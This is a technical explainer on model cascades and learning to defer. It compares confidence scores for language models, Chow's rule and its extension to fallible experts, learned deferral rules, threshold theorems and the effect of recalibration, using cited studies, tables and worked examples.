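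Gupta and colleagues then added two kinds of hidden states, which they call embeddings, to the rule's 22 numbers. One was the small model's final hidden states, averaged over the tokens of its answer. The other was the large model's hidden state for the first token, taken from its first decoder layer. With both additions, the rule had the largest area on 13 of the 17 datasets. The gains were greatest in classification, where the first token often contains the whole answer. But getting the large model's hidden state means running part of that model on every input. In FLAN-T5, this part is substantial because the decoder runs only after the whole encoder.

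Gupta and colleagues also report results for three datasets with only the small model's hidden states added. They measure the AUROC for predicting whether the large model does better than the small one.

| Rule | MNLI | TriviaQA | German to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Best quantile | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Trained on quantiles | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
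| Trained, with small model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Trained, with both models' hidden states | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Most of the rule's improvement over the sum came without hidden states. On MNLI, the rule raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.86 using only the small model's token probabilities, so the sum had omitted a lot of useful information in the outputs. Training also taught the rule when the large model tends to succeed, which no fixed score takes into account. Adding the small model's hidden states raised the AUROC by a further 0.06 on MNLI, 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on translation. This suggests that hidden states contain additional useful information for short classification answers, but little that this rule could use for longer text.

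### The same scores on newer models

Later work ranked the fixed scores differently. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) compared six of them on a cascade of two PaLM-2 models from Google. The plain average worked best for both classification and translation, and the 0.4 quantile was comparable. They fine-tuned the small model for its place in the cascade, which may have affected the result. They also mixed queries from different tasks under one threshold, while Gupta and colleagues evaluated each dataset separately. Length bias probably does more harm in a mixed stream, because it contains both very short and very long answers.

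Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with raw token scores. A router trained on a zero-padded list of these scores did about as well as their average on classification but much worse on generation, especially translation.

*UCCI* (2026) describes a cascade that averages the margin between the top two tokens over the answer, then uses held-out data to convert the average into an estimated error rate. Like the average log-probability, this average can hide a doubtful name.

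With a small recent model, scores computed from token probabilities can be weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, when it answers without reasoning. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.62 for the probability of the whole sequence and 0.63 for perplexity. It was 0.80 for SelfCheckGPT, which ignores token probabilities and checks whether repeated answers to the same prompt agree.

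### Agreement between answers

The simplest measure of agreement is self-consistency. The system runs the model K times on the same prompt, with random sampling so that the answers can differ, and the score is the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If eight out of ten runs say Canberra, the score is 0.8. This method uses only the text of the answers, so it works with a service that doesn't return probabilities. But it requires K full generations, which can use up the computation a cascade is meant to save.

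Agreement between different models can replace repeated runs of one model. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, had several small models answer each prompt. The system kept the answer with the highest average similarity to the others and used that similarity as its confidence score. If the score was low, the system sent the prompt to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table compares the agreement score's area under the deferral curve with the best result from summed, averaged or quantile token scores on a single small model.

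| Task | Agreement | Best token score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.835 | 0.822 | 0.805 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | 0.264 | 0.261 | 0.258 |
| French to English | 0.747 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| TriviaQA | 0.772 | 0.774 | – |

Agreement did better on three of the four tasks, but the difference was clear only on SQuAD. Token scores did slightly better on TriviaQA, where the models have to recall facts instead of finding them in a passage. Part of agreement's advantage comes from having several answers to choose from, rather than from deferring the right inputs. Soiffer and colleagues picked the best configuration of each method by this same area, so both columns are somewhat optimistic.

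Agreement between free-text answers depends on what counts as the same answer. If exact wording has to match, ten runs that give "Canberra" four times, "It is Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice have a self-consistency of only 0.4. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the method has four steps:

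1. Sample k answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, according to a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each cluster c to get p(c).
4. Compute the entropy over clusters, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

A simpler version uses the share of answers in each cluster as p(c), so it needs no token probabilities. In the Canberra example, the entropy over wordings is 1.28 nats. The two clusters have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy over meanings is 0.50 nats. The difference of 0.78 nats comes only from the choice of words. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of language models that take audio input, justifies measuring entropy over meanings on the grounds that sequence likelihood cannot separate variation in wording from uncertainty about the answer.

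Clustering requires more computation on top of sampling. Comparing every pair among ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks with the second model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) therefore favours self-consistency, which captures similar information with less computation because it needs only the share of the most consistent answer. This share is easy to calculate when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but with free text the system still needs a way to recognise two wordings of the same answer.

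### When agreement misleads

Neither self-consistency nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model answers Sydney in all ten runs, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, just as they would be if it had answered Canberra every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent only if the model's ordinary answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the model's most probable answer is wrong. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) similarly describes agreement as suited to detecting arbitrary errors that change from one run to the next.

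The opposite failure happens when a question has several right answers, the case studied in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). Asked to name a noble gas, a model might answer helium in four runs, neon in three and argon in three. Every answer is right, but self-consistency is only 0.4 and semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, close to the maximum for three clusters. A policy based on either score would probably defer the question, even though the model can answer it correctly.

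A long text is harder to score because it can contain both true and false statements. *SeSE* (2025) describes how researchers adapt semantic entropy for such texts. They split the text into separate claims, pair each claim with questions, compute the semantic entropy of the answers to each question and average the results. This can show which claim is doubtful, but the amount of computation depends on the number of claims and questions as well as the number of samples.

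A deferral policy also requires an estimate of how often the model is right at each level of agreement. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns this during use from the human experts who receive its deferred questions. Experts never check the answers that the system accepts, so if it overestimates the accuracy of answers with, say, 80% agreement, it will accept all of them and never get the labels that would correct the mistake. The method avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each level, so the system defers more until it has enough evidence. It also takes into account that each deferral lengthens the experts' queue.

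### Asking the model for its confidence

A designer can also ask the model how confident it is. One method is to give the model the question and its answer, ask for the probability that the answer is correct, and use the number it writes as the confidence score. Another, known as P(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true" as the score. Either method takes one short extra call, or only a few extra tokens if the model states its confidence along with the answer.

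Asking a model to state its confidence fails when the model has learned something false, because the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it and rate it 95% likely. Stated confidence also tends to be too high, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* reports that better prompts don't consistently fix this. Training can help, for instance by minimising the squared difference between the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct.

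Early results for stated confidence were discouraging. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Shrivastava and colleagues that stated confidence was a worse guide to whether an answer was correct than softmax probabilities, even when those probabilities came from a different and weaker model. Results are much better for models that reason before answering.

### Models that reason at length

Token scores are awkward to apply to a model that writes out long reasoning before answering. An average over the whole response mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning is. A score for the answer tokens alone can also be misleading, because once the reasoning has reached "so the total is 12", the model will write "12" with near certainty, even if the reasoning was wrong. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) tests both approaches and reports AUROCs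 as low as 0.31 and as high as 0.82 for token probability and entropy.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, instead tested signals that need only the text. They used three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Most questions were multiple choice, and some mathematics problems required a numerical answer. For each question, they took the most common answer across the samples and computed three scores: the model's average stated confidence when it gave that answer, the share of samples that gave it, and the mean of these two. The table shows the AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

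| Tasks | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

A single stated confidence did better on average than agreement between two samples, with half the compute. Agreement improved with more samples but was still slightly behind at eight. Del and colleagues suggest that a model may already consider and discard several candidate answers within one long chain of reasoning, so a single sample could capture some of the uncertainty that would otherwise show up only as disagreement between samples. In a comparison with gpt-oss-20b at equal token budgets, agreement worked much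 less well as a confidence score with long reasoning than with short.

Combining the two signals with two samples beat using either signal alone with eight samples in all three groups of tasks. This is partly because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence can break those ties. Agreement can also separate questions with the same stated confidence. If the model states 0.9 for two questions and its samples agree on only one of them, the combined scores are 0.95 and 0.70.

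The averages hide large differences between subjects. On law questions, stated confidence was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57 from one sample and 0.59 from eight, while agreement reached 0.67 with eight. Combining agreement with the model's rating of its own answer can also give poor results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports that BSDetector, which combines them, had an AUROC of 0.45 for Llama-3.2-1B on the benchmark where SelfCheckGPT reached 0.80.

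Each extra sample from a reasoning model also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate another full chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample. In a cascade, a second sample from the small model may take as much compute as calling the large one, so the designer has to compare the two before choosing a score that needs a second sample.

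## When a confidence threshold is the best rule, and when it is not

Deferring whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold is the best possible policy if two conditions hold. The confidence score must rank inputs by the model's true chance of being right, and the system must gain more from deferring inputs where that chance is lower. A poor score breaks the first condition. The second can fail even with a perfect score, because the gain from deferring also depends on which inputs the expert gets right.

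### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the chance that the model's answer to input x is right. The policy has two options for that input:

- answer, with an expected cost of 1 − η(x)
- abstain, at a cost of c

The expected loss is an average over all inputs, and the decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on another. The policy therefore minimises it by choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input. It should abstain when 1 − η(x) > c, or equivalently when η(x) < 1 − c. This is Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper on error and rejection.

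If the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, the X-ray classifier should answer only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right. If the penalty is more than 2/3, it should always answer, because the most likely of the three classes always has a probability of at least 1/3.

Chow's rule is the theoretical justification for thresholding the maximum softmax probability. This maximum equals η(x) if the softmax probabilities are the true ones. If the designer sets the threshold on labelled data, the maximum only has to rank inputs in the same order as η(x).

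### The best rule when the expert can be wrong

Chow's rule treats every abstention as equally costly. With a fallible expert, deferral is a better deal on some inputs than on others. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best rule for this case in the same way. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the chances that the model and the expert are right on x, and let c be the cost of calling the expert:

- keeping the model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − η₁(x)
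- deferring has an expected cost of 1 − η₂(x) + c

The policy should defer when the expert's advantage, η₂(x) − η₁(x), is larger than the cost of the call, c. If the expert is always right, then η₂(x) = 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. Mozannar and Sontag had earlier proved the version with c = 0.

If the designer caps the deferral rate instead of setting a penalty c for each deferral, the policy defers the inputs where the expert's advantage, η₂(x) − η₁(x), is largest, until it reaches the cap or the expert no longer has an advantage. With a penalty, a wrong decision raises the expected loss by the difference between the expert's advantage and c, so mistakes on inputs near the boundary do little harm.

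The next example has two groups of equal size.

| | Model is right | Expert is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Group B | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.6 on every input in group A and 0.5 on every input in group B. These scores are perfectly calibrated and rank the inputs correctly by the model's chance of being right. If the expert has time for half of the inputs, a threshold policy defers group B.

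| Inputs deferred | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Group B | 50% |
| A random half | 61.25% |
| Group A | 72.5% |
| All | 67.5% |

The threshold policy does worse than deferring nothing and 22.5 points worse than deferring group A. Better calibration can't help, because the confidence values are already correct. Deferring group B would be a mistake even if the expert had unlimited time.

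Jitkrittum and colleagues state the condition that this example violates. A threshold on η₁(x) gives the same deferral curve as the best rule if, for any two inputs, the expert's advantage is larger on the one the model is less likely to get right.

The simplest case that meets the condition is an expert who is equally accurate everywhere. If the expert were right on 90% of both groups, deferring would gain 30 points for group A and 40 for group B, so B should be deferred first. The same order is correct if the expert is right on 95% of group A and 90% of group B, because the gains are then 35 and 40 points. The order reverses only if the expert's accuracy falls by more than 10 points from A to B, which is how much the model's accuracy falls.

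Confidence thresholds often do as well as more complicated policies, partly because a large general model tends to be fairly accurate on most of the inputs that are difficult for a small model. Deferral therefore usually helps most on the inputs where the small model is least accurate.

### Learning where the expert is right

The best rule requires knowing the second model's chance of being right on each input, but a cascade can't call that model just to decide whether to call it. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a post-hoc deferral rule that uses only the first model's outputs to predict a target that depends on both models. They test three such targets on held-out labelled data. Gupta and colleagues later built a similar rule for text.

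| Name | Target | When the policy defers |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, 0 otherwise | The prediction exceeds c |
| Diff-Prob | The second model's probability for the true class, minus the first model's | The prediction exceeds c |
| MaxProb | The second model's maximum softmax probability | The prediction exceeds the first model's maximum softmax probability by more than c |

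A confidence threshold can fail badly if the second model is a specialist. In one experiment on ImageNet, the first model was MobileNet V2, a small image classifier. The second was the larger EfficientNet B0, trained on every image from ImageNet's 119 dog classes but only a fraction of the other images.

When that fraction was 100%, so that the second model was also a generalist, the confidence threshold was hard to beat. When it was 4% or 2%, the threshold did much worse than a rule that compared the two models' confidences, because the threshold also deferred images that weren't of dogs. The comparison rule has to run both models on every image, so it only shows how much room there is for improvement. The learned rules run only the first model before deciding whether to defer, and they also beat the threshold when the second model was a specialist, especially at low deferral rates.

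The learned rules did this without hidden states, using only the first model's full softmax vector. Suppose this vector has 0.40 for terrier, 0.35 for spaniel and 0.25 for bus on one image, and 0.40 for bus, 0.35 for lorry and 0.25 for terrier on another. Both images have the same maximum softmax probability, margin and entropy, because these scores ignore which class each probability belongs to. But the first vector has 0.75 of its probability on dog breeds, so the first image is probably worth sending to a dog specialist.

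Some failures of confidence scores therefore come from reducing the softmax vector to one number, and a policy that uses the whole vector can avoid them. If a rule trained on hidden states beats the maximum softmax probability, the hidden states may not be the reason, because a rule trained on the softmax vector might have beaten it too.

A confidence threshold can also do badly when some training labels are noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then trained ResNet 8 as the first model and the deeper ResNet 14 as the second. Neither network can learn much about the noisy classes, so deferring those images gains almost nothing. But the first model has low confidence on them, so a threshold defers them first and wastes many of its deferrals. The learned rules were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates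 because they could learn not to defer images where the first model's confidence was extremely low.

The last experiment tested distribution shift. ResNet 8 and ResNet 56 were trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images for each common class and 50 for each rare class. The test set had equal numbers from every class, so rare classes were much more frequent than in training. ResNet 56 was more accurate on them overall than ResNet 8. Diff-01 learned to defer images from the rare classes, and its advantage over the confidence threshold was clearer with 25 or 50 common classes than with no shift.

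Learned deferral rules don't always help. If the second model outputs the true probabilities, the first model's outputs are already estimates of them, and a small network trained on those outputs is unlikely to produce better estimates. If the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's outputs, the best available prediction of those errors is a constant, and MaxProb reduces to a confidence threshold.

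Learned deferral rules can also overfit. When the dog specialist had also trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and Diff-01 fitted its own training data well but failed on the test images. Its network had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 16 units, but because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the first layer alone had 64,000 weights.

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far Diff-01 can fall short of the best rule. Part of the bound depends on how closely the network could match the true gain with unlimited data, and the rest on the number of held-out examples. If the network could match the true gain exactly, the bound would shrink roughly with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it would take about 16 times as many. The actual shortfall may be much smaller than the bound, but a threshold on a fixed score has only one number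 to fit.

### Training the decision to defer

A designer can train the classifier and the deferral decision together instead of adding a deferral rule to a finished classifier. The goal is to minimise the number of errors the whole system makes, but gradient descent can't do this directly because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum gives the right decisions.

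Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds a "defer" output to the classifier's usual classes and applies the softmax to all the outputs together. For a training example with true label y, the loss is:

- −ln p(y) − ln p(defer) if the expert is right
- −ln p(y) if the expert is wrong

Each example therefore raises the probability of the true class, and examples that the expert gets right also raise the probability of deferring.

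The best outputs for an input x follow from averaging this loss over the possible labels. With ηₖ for the true probability of class k and e for the expert's chance of being right, the average is:

−Σ ηₖ ln p(k) − e ln p(defer)

An expression of this form is smallest when the output probabilities are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. Suppose the true probabilities for a scan are 0.5 for pneumonia, 0.3 for another abnormality and 0.2 for a clear lung, and the radiologist has a 70% chance of being right. The weights sum to 1.7, so the best outputs are 0.29, 0.18 and 0.12 for the classes and 0.41 for "defer". "Defer" has the highest probability, so the scan goes to the radiologist. If the radiologist had a 40% chance of being right, the outputs for pneumonia and "defer" would be 0.36 and 0.29, and the classifier would answer.

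A system that exactly minimizes the loss defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right, which is the best rule when calling the expert carries no penalty. A real network trained on limited data only approximates this rule.

In a standard network, the "defer" output has its own weight vector, which the final layer applies to the last hidden state. The deferral decision can therefore use information that the class logits don't contain, and training can shape the hidden state to carry information about the expert. But this approach requires retraining the classifier, which can take too much compute for a large pretrained model. Later methods, often called post-hoc or two-stage learning to defer, leave the classifier fixed and train only the deferral rule, as Diff-01 does.

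### Density ratios and the reweighted posterior

Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, also leave both models fixed, but they train the rule by comparing the kinds of data on which each model does well. They define a model's ideal distribution as a reweighted version of the real data on which the model has a low loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the real data. With their choice of penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each input's weight is proportional to:

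exp(−expected loss / γ)

The temperature γ controls the strength of the reweighting. The policy divides an input's weight in the model's ideal distribution by its weight in the expert's, and it defers the inputs with the lowest ratios.

In the two-group example, suppose each error counts as a loss of 1 and γ is 0.5. In group A, the expected losses are 0.4 for the model and 0.05 for the expert, so the ratio is exp(−0.8)/exp(−0.1) = 0.50. In group B, it is exp(−1)/exp(−1.2) = 1.22. Both figures leave out the same constant factor. The policy correctly defers group A first. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so ranking by the ratio gives the same order as the best rule.

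A designer can't easily train a rule on these weights, because they require the expected loss for each input, and most datasets have only one label per input. Soen and colleagues therefore use the average of exp(−loss/γ) over the labels instead of the exponential of the average loss. Each labelled example can then contribute separately:

1. Make two copies of the example, one marked "keep" and one marked "defer".
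2. Weight the "keep" copy by exp(−model's loss/γ) and the "defer" copy by exp(−expert's loss/γ).
3. Train a small network to tell the two kinds of copy apart, and use its output as the deferral score.

With γ = 0.5, a right answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0.14. If only the expert is right, the "defer" copy counts about seven times as much as the "keep" copy. If the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, the copies count equally.

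Changing the order of the average and the exponential changes the policy. Soen and colleagues relate the new policy to a Chow-type rule that uses a reweighted posterior, or set of class probabilities, for each input. The reweighting multiplies each class's true probability by exp(−expert's loss/γ), where the loss is the one the expert would have if that class were correct, and then rescales the results to sum to one.

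Suppose the true probabilities for a scan are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expert answers pneumonia, and the model answers "other abnormality". Reweighting favours the cases in which the expert is right, so the probabilities become 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, and the expert's advantage over the model rises from 0.20 to 0.81. With a matching threshold, the trained policy defers only inputs that the reweighted rule would also defer. Soen and colleagues consider the reweighting useful because it emphasises uncertainty that the expert can resolve.

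The policy can also put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the model and expert have chances of 0.70 and 0.90 of being right on one input, and 0.10 and 0.25 on another. Deferring the first gains 20 points and deferring the second gains 15, so the policy should defer the first sooner. With γ = 0.5 for both models, the ratios are 0.81 and 0.63, and the policy defers the second sooner. Soen and colleagues prove that, with the right temperatures, minimising their loss leads to the best rule when each answer is either right or wrong. But if calling the expert has a cost, the two models need different temperatures, and the proof covers only one cost at a time. Their main experiments use the same temperature for both models and vary the threshold, so the evidence for the method there is its measured performance.

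They tested it on CIFAR-100 and two sets of medical images, PathMNIST and DermaMNIST, with versions that had noisy labels, rare classes or a specialist expert. As in the earlier experiments, the learned rules used features computed from the first model's softmax probabilities. The results were mixed:

- On clean data, all the methods performed similarly, including the confidence threshold.
- On corrupted data, the density-ratio method was generally best or second best, and it consistently beat the confidence threshold.
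- Diff-01 did better on CIFAR-100 with rare classes and on DermaMNIST with a specialist, but it failed badly on PathMNIST with a specialist.
- An earlier two-stage method did well on PathMNIST at deferral rates below about 30% but fell well behind at higher rates.

The density-ratio method has two main versions, which use different losses, and one of them also lost accuracy on PathMNIST with a specialist. The learned deferral rules also had an advantage in the tests with noisy labels and rare classes, because they were trained on clean held-out data while the classifiers were trained on corrupted data. Some of their gain over the confidence threshold may come from those cleaner labels.

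### Threshold theorems for language-model cascades

In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about when a cascade of a small language model and a larger one can rely on a threshold. The designer sets a maximum error rate and looks for the cheapest policy that meets it.

They first assume that the larger model is always right. Raising the threshold then defers more queries, which can raise the cost but never the error rate. The best threshold is therefore the lowest one that meets the target error rate. In their worked example, confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer with confidence β is wrong with probability 1 − β. With a threshold of θ, the error rate is (1 − θ)²/2. A target of 8% requires a threshold of 0.6, which defers 60% of the queries, and a target of 2% requires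 a threshold of 0.8, which defers 80%.

They then allow the larger model to make errors, but assume that its errors are independent of the small model's. The larger model's error rate on deferred queries is then constant, whatever the small model's confidence. If this constant is 10% in the same example, the error rate of the whole system is (1 − θ)²/2 + 0.1θ. It is 50% with no deferral, 10% at a threshold of 0.8 and 9.5% at 0.9, then returns to 10% when the policy defers everything. Deferring the last tenth of the queries raises the error rate because the small model is right on more than 90% of them. Since the error rate can now rise as well as fall as the threshold increases, the thresholds that meet a target may form several separate ranges, but the lowest threshold that meets it still defers the fewest queries.

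This result depends mostly on the independence assumption. Jitkrittum and colleagues had already shown that confidence suffices when the expert has a constant error rate, the simplest such case. Independence is often doubtful, since a question with missing information or a wrong reference answer is hard for both models.

Charalampakos and colleagues also prove that a threshold policy is the best of all policies that use only the confidence score, including those without a threshold, under two assumptions. The first is the constant error rate, and the second is that the small model's error rate never rises as its confidence rises.

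A small example shows why the first assumption matters even for policies that read only the score.

| Small model's confidence | Small model is right | Larger model is right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| High | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The small model's accuracy rises with its confidence, as the second assumption requires. But the best policy defers only the medium-confidence queries, and a single threshold can't defer those without also deferring all the low-confidence ones, which don't benefit from deferral.

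For classification, Charalampakos and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each class that the small model might predict. They prove that under the best policy, the difference between the two models' error rates is the same for every class, except classes where the policy defers everything or nothing. This difference is the small model's error rate on answers whose confidence is exactly at the class's threshold, minus the larger model's average error rate for the class.

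Suppose, for simplicity, that the larger model is always right, and that the smaller model's answers exactly at the threshold are wrong 30% of the time for pneumonia and 10% of the time for a clear lung. Deferring 10 more scans at the pneumonia threshold removes three expected errors. The policy can then stop deferring 30 scans at the clear-lung threshold, which adds three expected errors. The expected error rate is unchanged, but the system defers 20 fewer scans, so the original thresholds weren't the best.

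Separate thresholds for each predicted class also relax the independence assumption, because they allow the larger model's error rate to differ between classes. If groups A and B in the earlier example were two predicted classes, this policy could defer all of A and keep all of B, reaching the best accuracy of 72.5% using only the predicted class and the confidence score.

Charalampakos and colleagues tested the class-specific thresholds on Gemma 3 models with one billion and four billion parameters. They report savings in computation, and the deferral rates in the table are calculated from those savings by subtraction. The random column shows the expected accuracy when the same share of queries is deferred at random. FrugalGPT, an existing cascade method that trains a separate language model to judge the small model's answers, deferred a similar share of queries on each dataset.

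| Dataset | Small model | Larger model | Share deferred | Thresholds | Random | FrugalGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 82% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 31% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fake news | 0.52 | 0.90 | 51% | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The thresholds matched the larger model's accuracy on three of the four datasets and clearly beat random deferral on all four. On AG News, though, they had to defer most queries. FrugalGPT did no better than random on two datasets but was slightly ahead on fake news.

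These results support threshold policies in practice, but they don't test the independence assumption. Charalampakos and colleagues chose the thresholds by counting both models' actual errors on sample data, which can produce good thresholds even when the errors are related. They also didn't test a policy that uses the small model's full softmax vector or hidden states, so a better policy may exist.

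A larger model isn't always better. In a translation test, the four-billion-parameter model scored 0.19 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the one-billion-parameter model scored 0.37. The best policy was to defer nothing, and the method found it. Deferring queries on the assumption that the larger model was always right would have made the translations worse.

### When extra information can't change the decision

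Whether a policy should read anything beyond the confidence score comes down to a question that Charalampakos and colleagues put in terms of sufficient statistics. A score is a sufficient statistic for the deferral decision if extra information could never change that decision. Let J stand for everything the policy could read, such as the score, the full logits and an embedding of the input. Let λ be the price of an error and c the extra cost of calling the larger model. When J takes the value j, the expected cost of keeping the answer minus the expected cost of deferring is:

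Δ(j) = λ × [P(small model wrong | j) − P(larger model wrong | j)] − c

The policy should defer when Δ(j) is positive, that is, when the larger model's advantage exceeds c/λ. The score is therefore sufficient if Δ has the same sign for all inputs with the same score. Knowing more about an input may then change the estimated advantage, but not the decision.

Suppose two equally common kinds of scan both have a score of 0.66, and c/λ is 0.05. If deferral gains 0.30 on one kind and 0.20 on the other, the policy should defer both, so it doesn't need to distinguish between them.

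Now suppose the gains are 0.30 and −0.10. The average gain is 0.10, so a policy that uses only the score defers both kinds, for a net benefit of 0.05 per scan. A policy that distinguishes them defers only the first kind, for a net benefit of 0.25 on half of the scans, or 0.125 per scan. The extra information therefore adds 0.075 per scan, which is equivalent to avoiding 7.5 errors for every hundred scans with that score.

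Whether the score is sufficient also depends on the cost of deferral. In the first case, with gains of 0.30 and 0.20, raising c/λ to 0.25 would make deferral worthwhile only for the first kind of scan, so the score would no longer be sufficient. For a score to be sufficient at every cost, all inputs with the same score must have the same gain. A simple threshold also requires the gain to fall as the score rises, as in the condition from Jitkrittum and colleagues.

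A hidden state can contain a lot of information that the score lacks without improving deferral decisions. It helps only if it separates inputs that have the same score but differ in whether deferring is worthwhile. A designer can test this on held-out data by grouping inputs with similar scores and training a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state, to predict which inputs are worth deferring. If the probe does no better than chance within the groups, the test gives no evidence that the hidden state would improve the policy.

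## Why recalibrating a score rarely changes which cases are deferred

Designers often recalibrate an overconfident model, for example with temperature scaling. A policy that defers a fixed share of inputs will still defer mostly the same ones, because it uses only the order of the scores, and most recalibration methods change that order little or not at all.

### Same order, same deferrals

Suppose the hospital's radiologists can read one scan in five, and the classifier gives five scans confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The policy defers the last one. If the classifier is overconfident, the designer might replace each score with its fourth power, which gives 0.96, 0.89, 0.81, 0.66 and 0.52. The last scan still has the lowest score, so the policy still defers it. The same is true of any strictly increasing function, because it keeps the scores in the same order. The policy accepts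 the same inputs at every level of coverage, so selective accuracy, AUROC and the deferral curve don't change.

This holds only when the designer fixes the coverage. A policy with a fixed threshold of 0.8 defers none of the five scans before recalibration and two after it. Recalibration changes how many cases such a policy defers, but not the order in which it would defer them.

Some recalibration methods lose part of the order. Histogram binning divides the scores into intervals and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its interval. If the classifier is right on 93% of held-out scans with scores from 0.9 to 1.0, the first four scans all get 0.93, and the policy can no longer rank them by score. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective classification because the choice among tied inputs is effectively random.

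### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot measure what a better order could gain. Their selective-classification gap is the difference, at a given coverage, between the perfect-ordering bound and the selective accuracy that the policy actually reaches:

Δ(c) = bound(*a*, c) − selective accuracy at coverage c

*a* is again the classifier's accuracy on all inputs. In the earlier example of ten predictions with errors at ranks 3 and 9, the gap at 50% coverage is 100% − 80%, or 20 points. Recalibrating the ten scores with a strictly increasing function doesn't change the gap. Moving the error at rank 3 to rank 10 reduces the gap to zero.

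The area under the gap, also known as the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, summarises all levels of coverage in one number. For the ten predictions, the mean of the gaps at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on is 0.13.

This average gives confident errors a lot of weight. The error at rank 3 counts at eight of the ten coverage levels, including some with only a few accepted answers, so it adds almost seven times as much to the average risk as the error at rank 9. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is suited to evaluating a single threshold and should not be averaged over many. They instead measure accepted errors as a share of all inputs. On that measure, the error at rank 3 counts four times as much as the one at rank 9.

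Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- **Label noise.** Some inputs don't determine the right answer, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
- **Model capacity.** The classifier may be too simple to learn the best possible rule.
- **Ranking error.** The score may place inputs that the classifier tends to get wrong above inputs that it tends to get right.
- **Sampling.** A finite test set gives a noisy estimate. An accuracy of 90% measured on 500 accepted scans has a standard error of about 1.3 points.
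- **Shift and imperfect training.** The data may change after deployment, and training may stop short of the best weights the network could have.

### How much of the gap is ranking error

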